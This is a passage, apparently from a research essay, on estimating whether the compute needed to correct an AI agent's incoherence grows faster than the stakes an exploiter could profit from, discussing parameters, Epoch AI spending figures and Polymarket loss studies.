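Researchers wouldn't need to measure h and k separately, because the ratio depends on them only through hᵏ, the yearly growth in the checking an agent needs. They could give successive models the same kind of work and count how many checks each needs before an exploiter's guaranteed profit falls below a fixed share of the stakes. Most existing tests measure how incoherent a model is, not how much compute it would take to fix the incoherence. Paleka and colleagues came closer by estimating the cost of several rounds of correction, but only for one small model.

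The growth in stakes is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If losses from incoherence grew as fast as Anthropic's spending, s would be 4 and the threshold for k would rise from 3.3 to 4.3. But a company can buy more compute without its AI making costlier mistakes. Losses are also hard to estimate. The two studies of Polymarket disagreed even though every trade there is on record.

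The model also shows only whether the ratio rises or falls, not how large it is now. If k is 3 and the other numbers are as assumed, a ratio that is 1,000 today would take 31 years to fall below 1.
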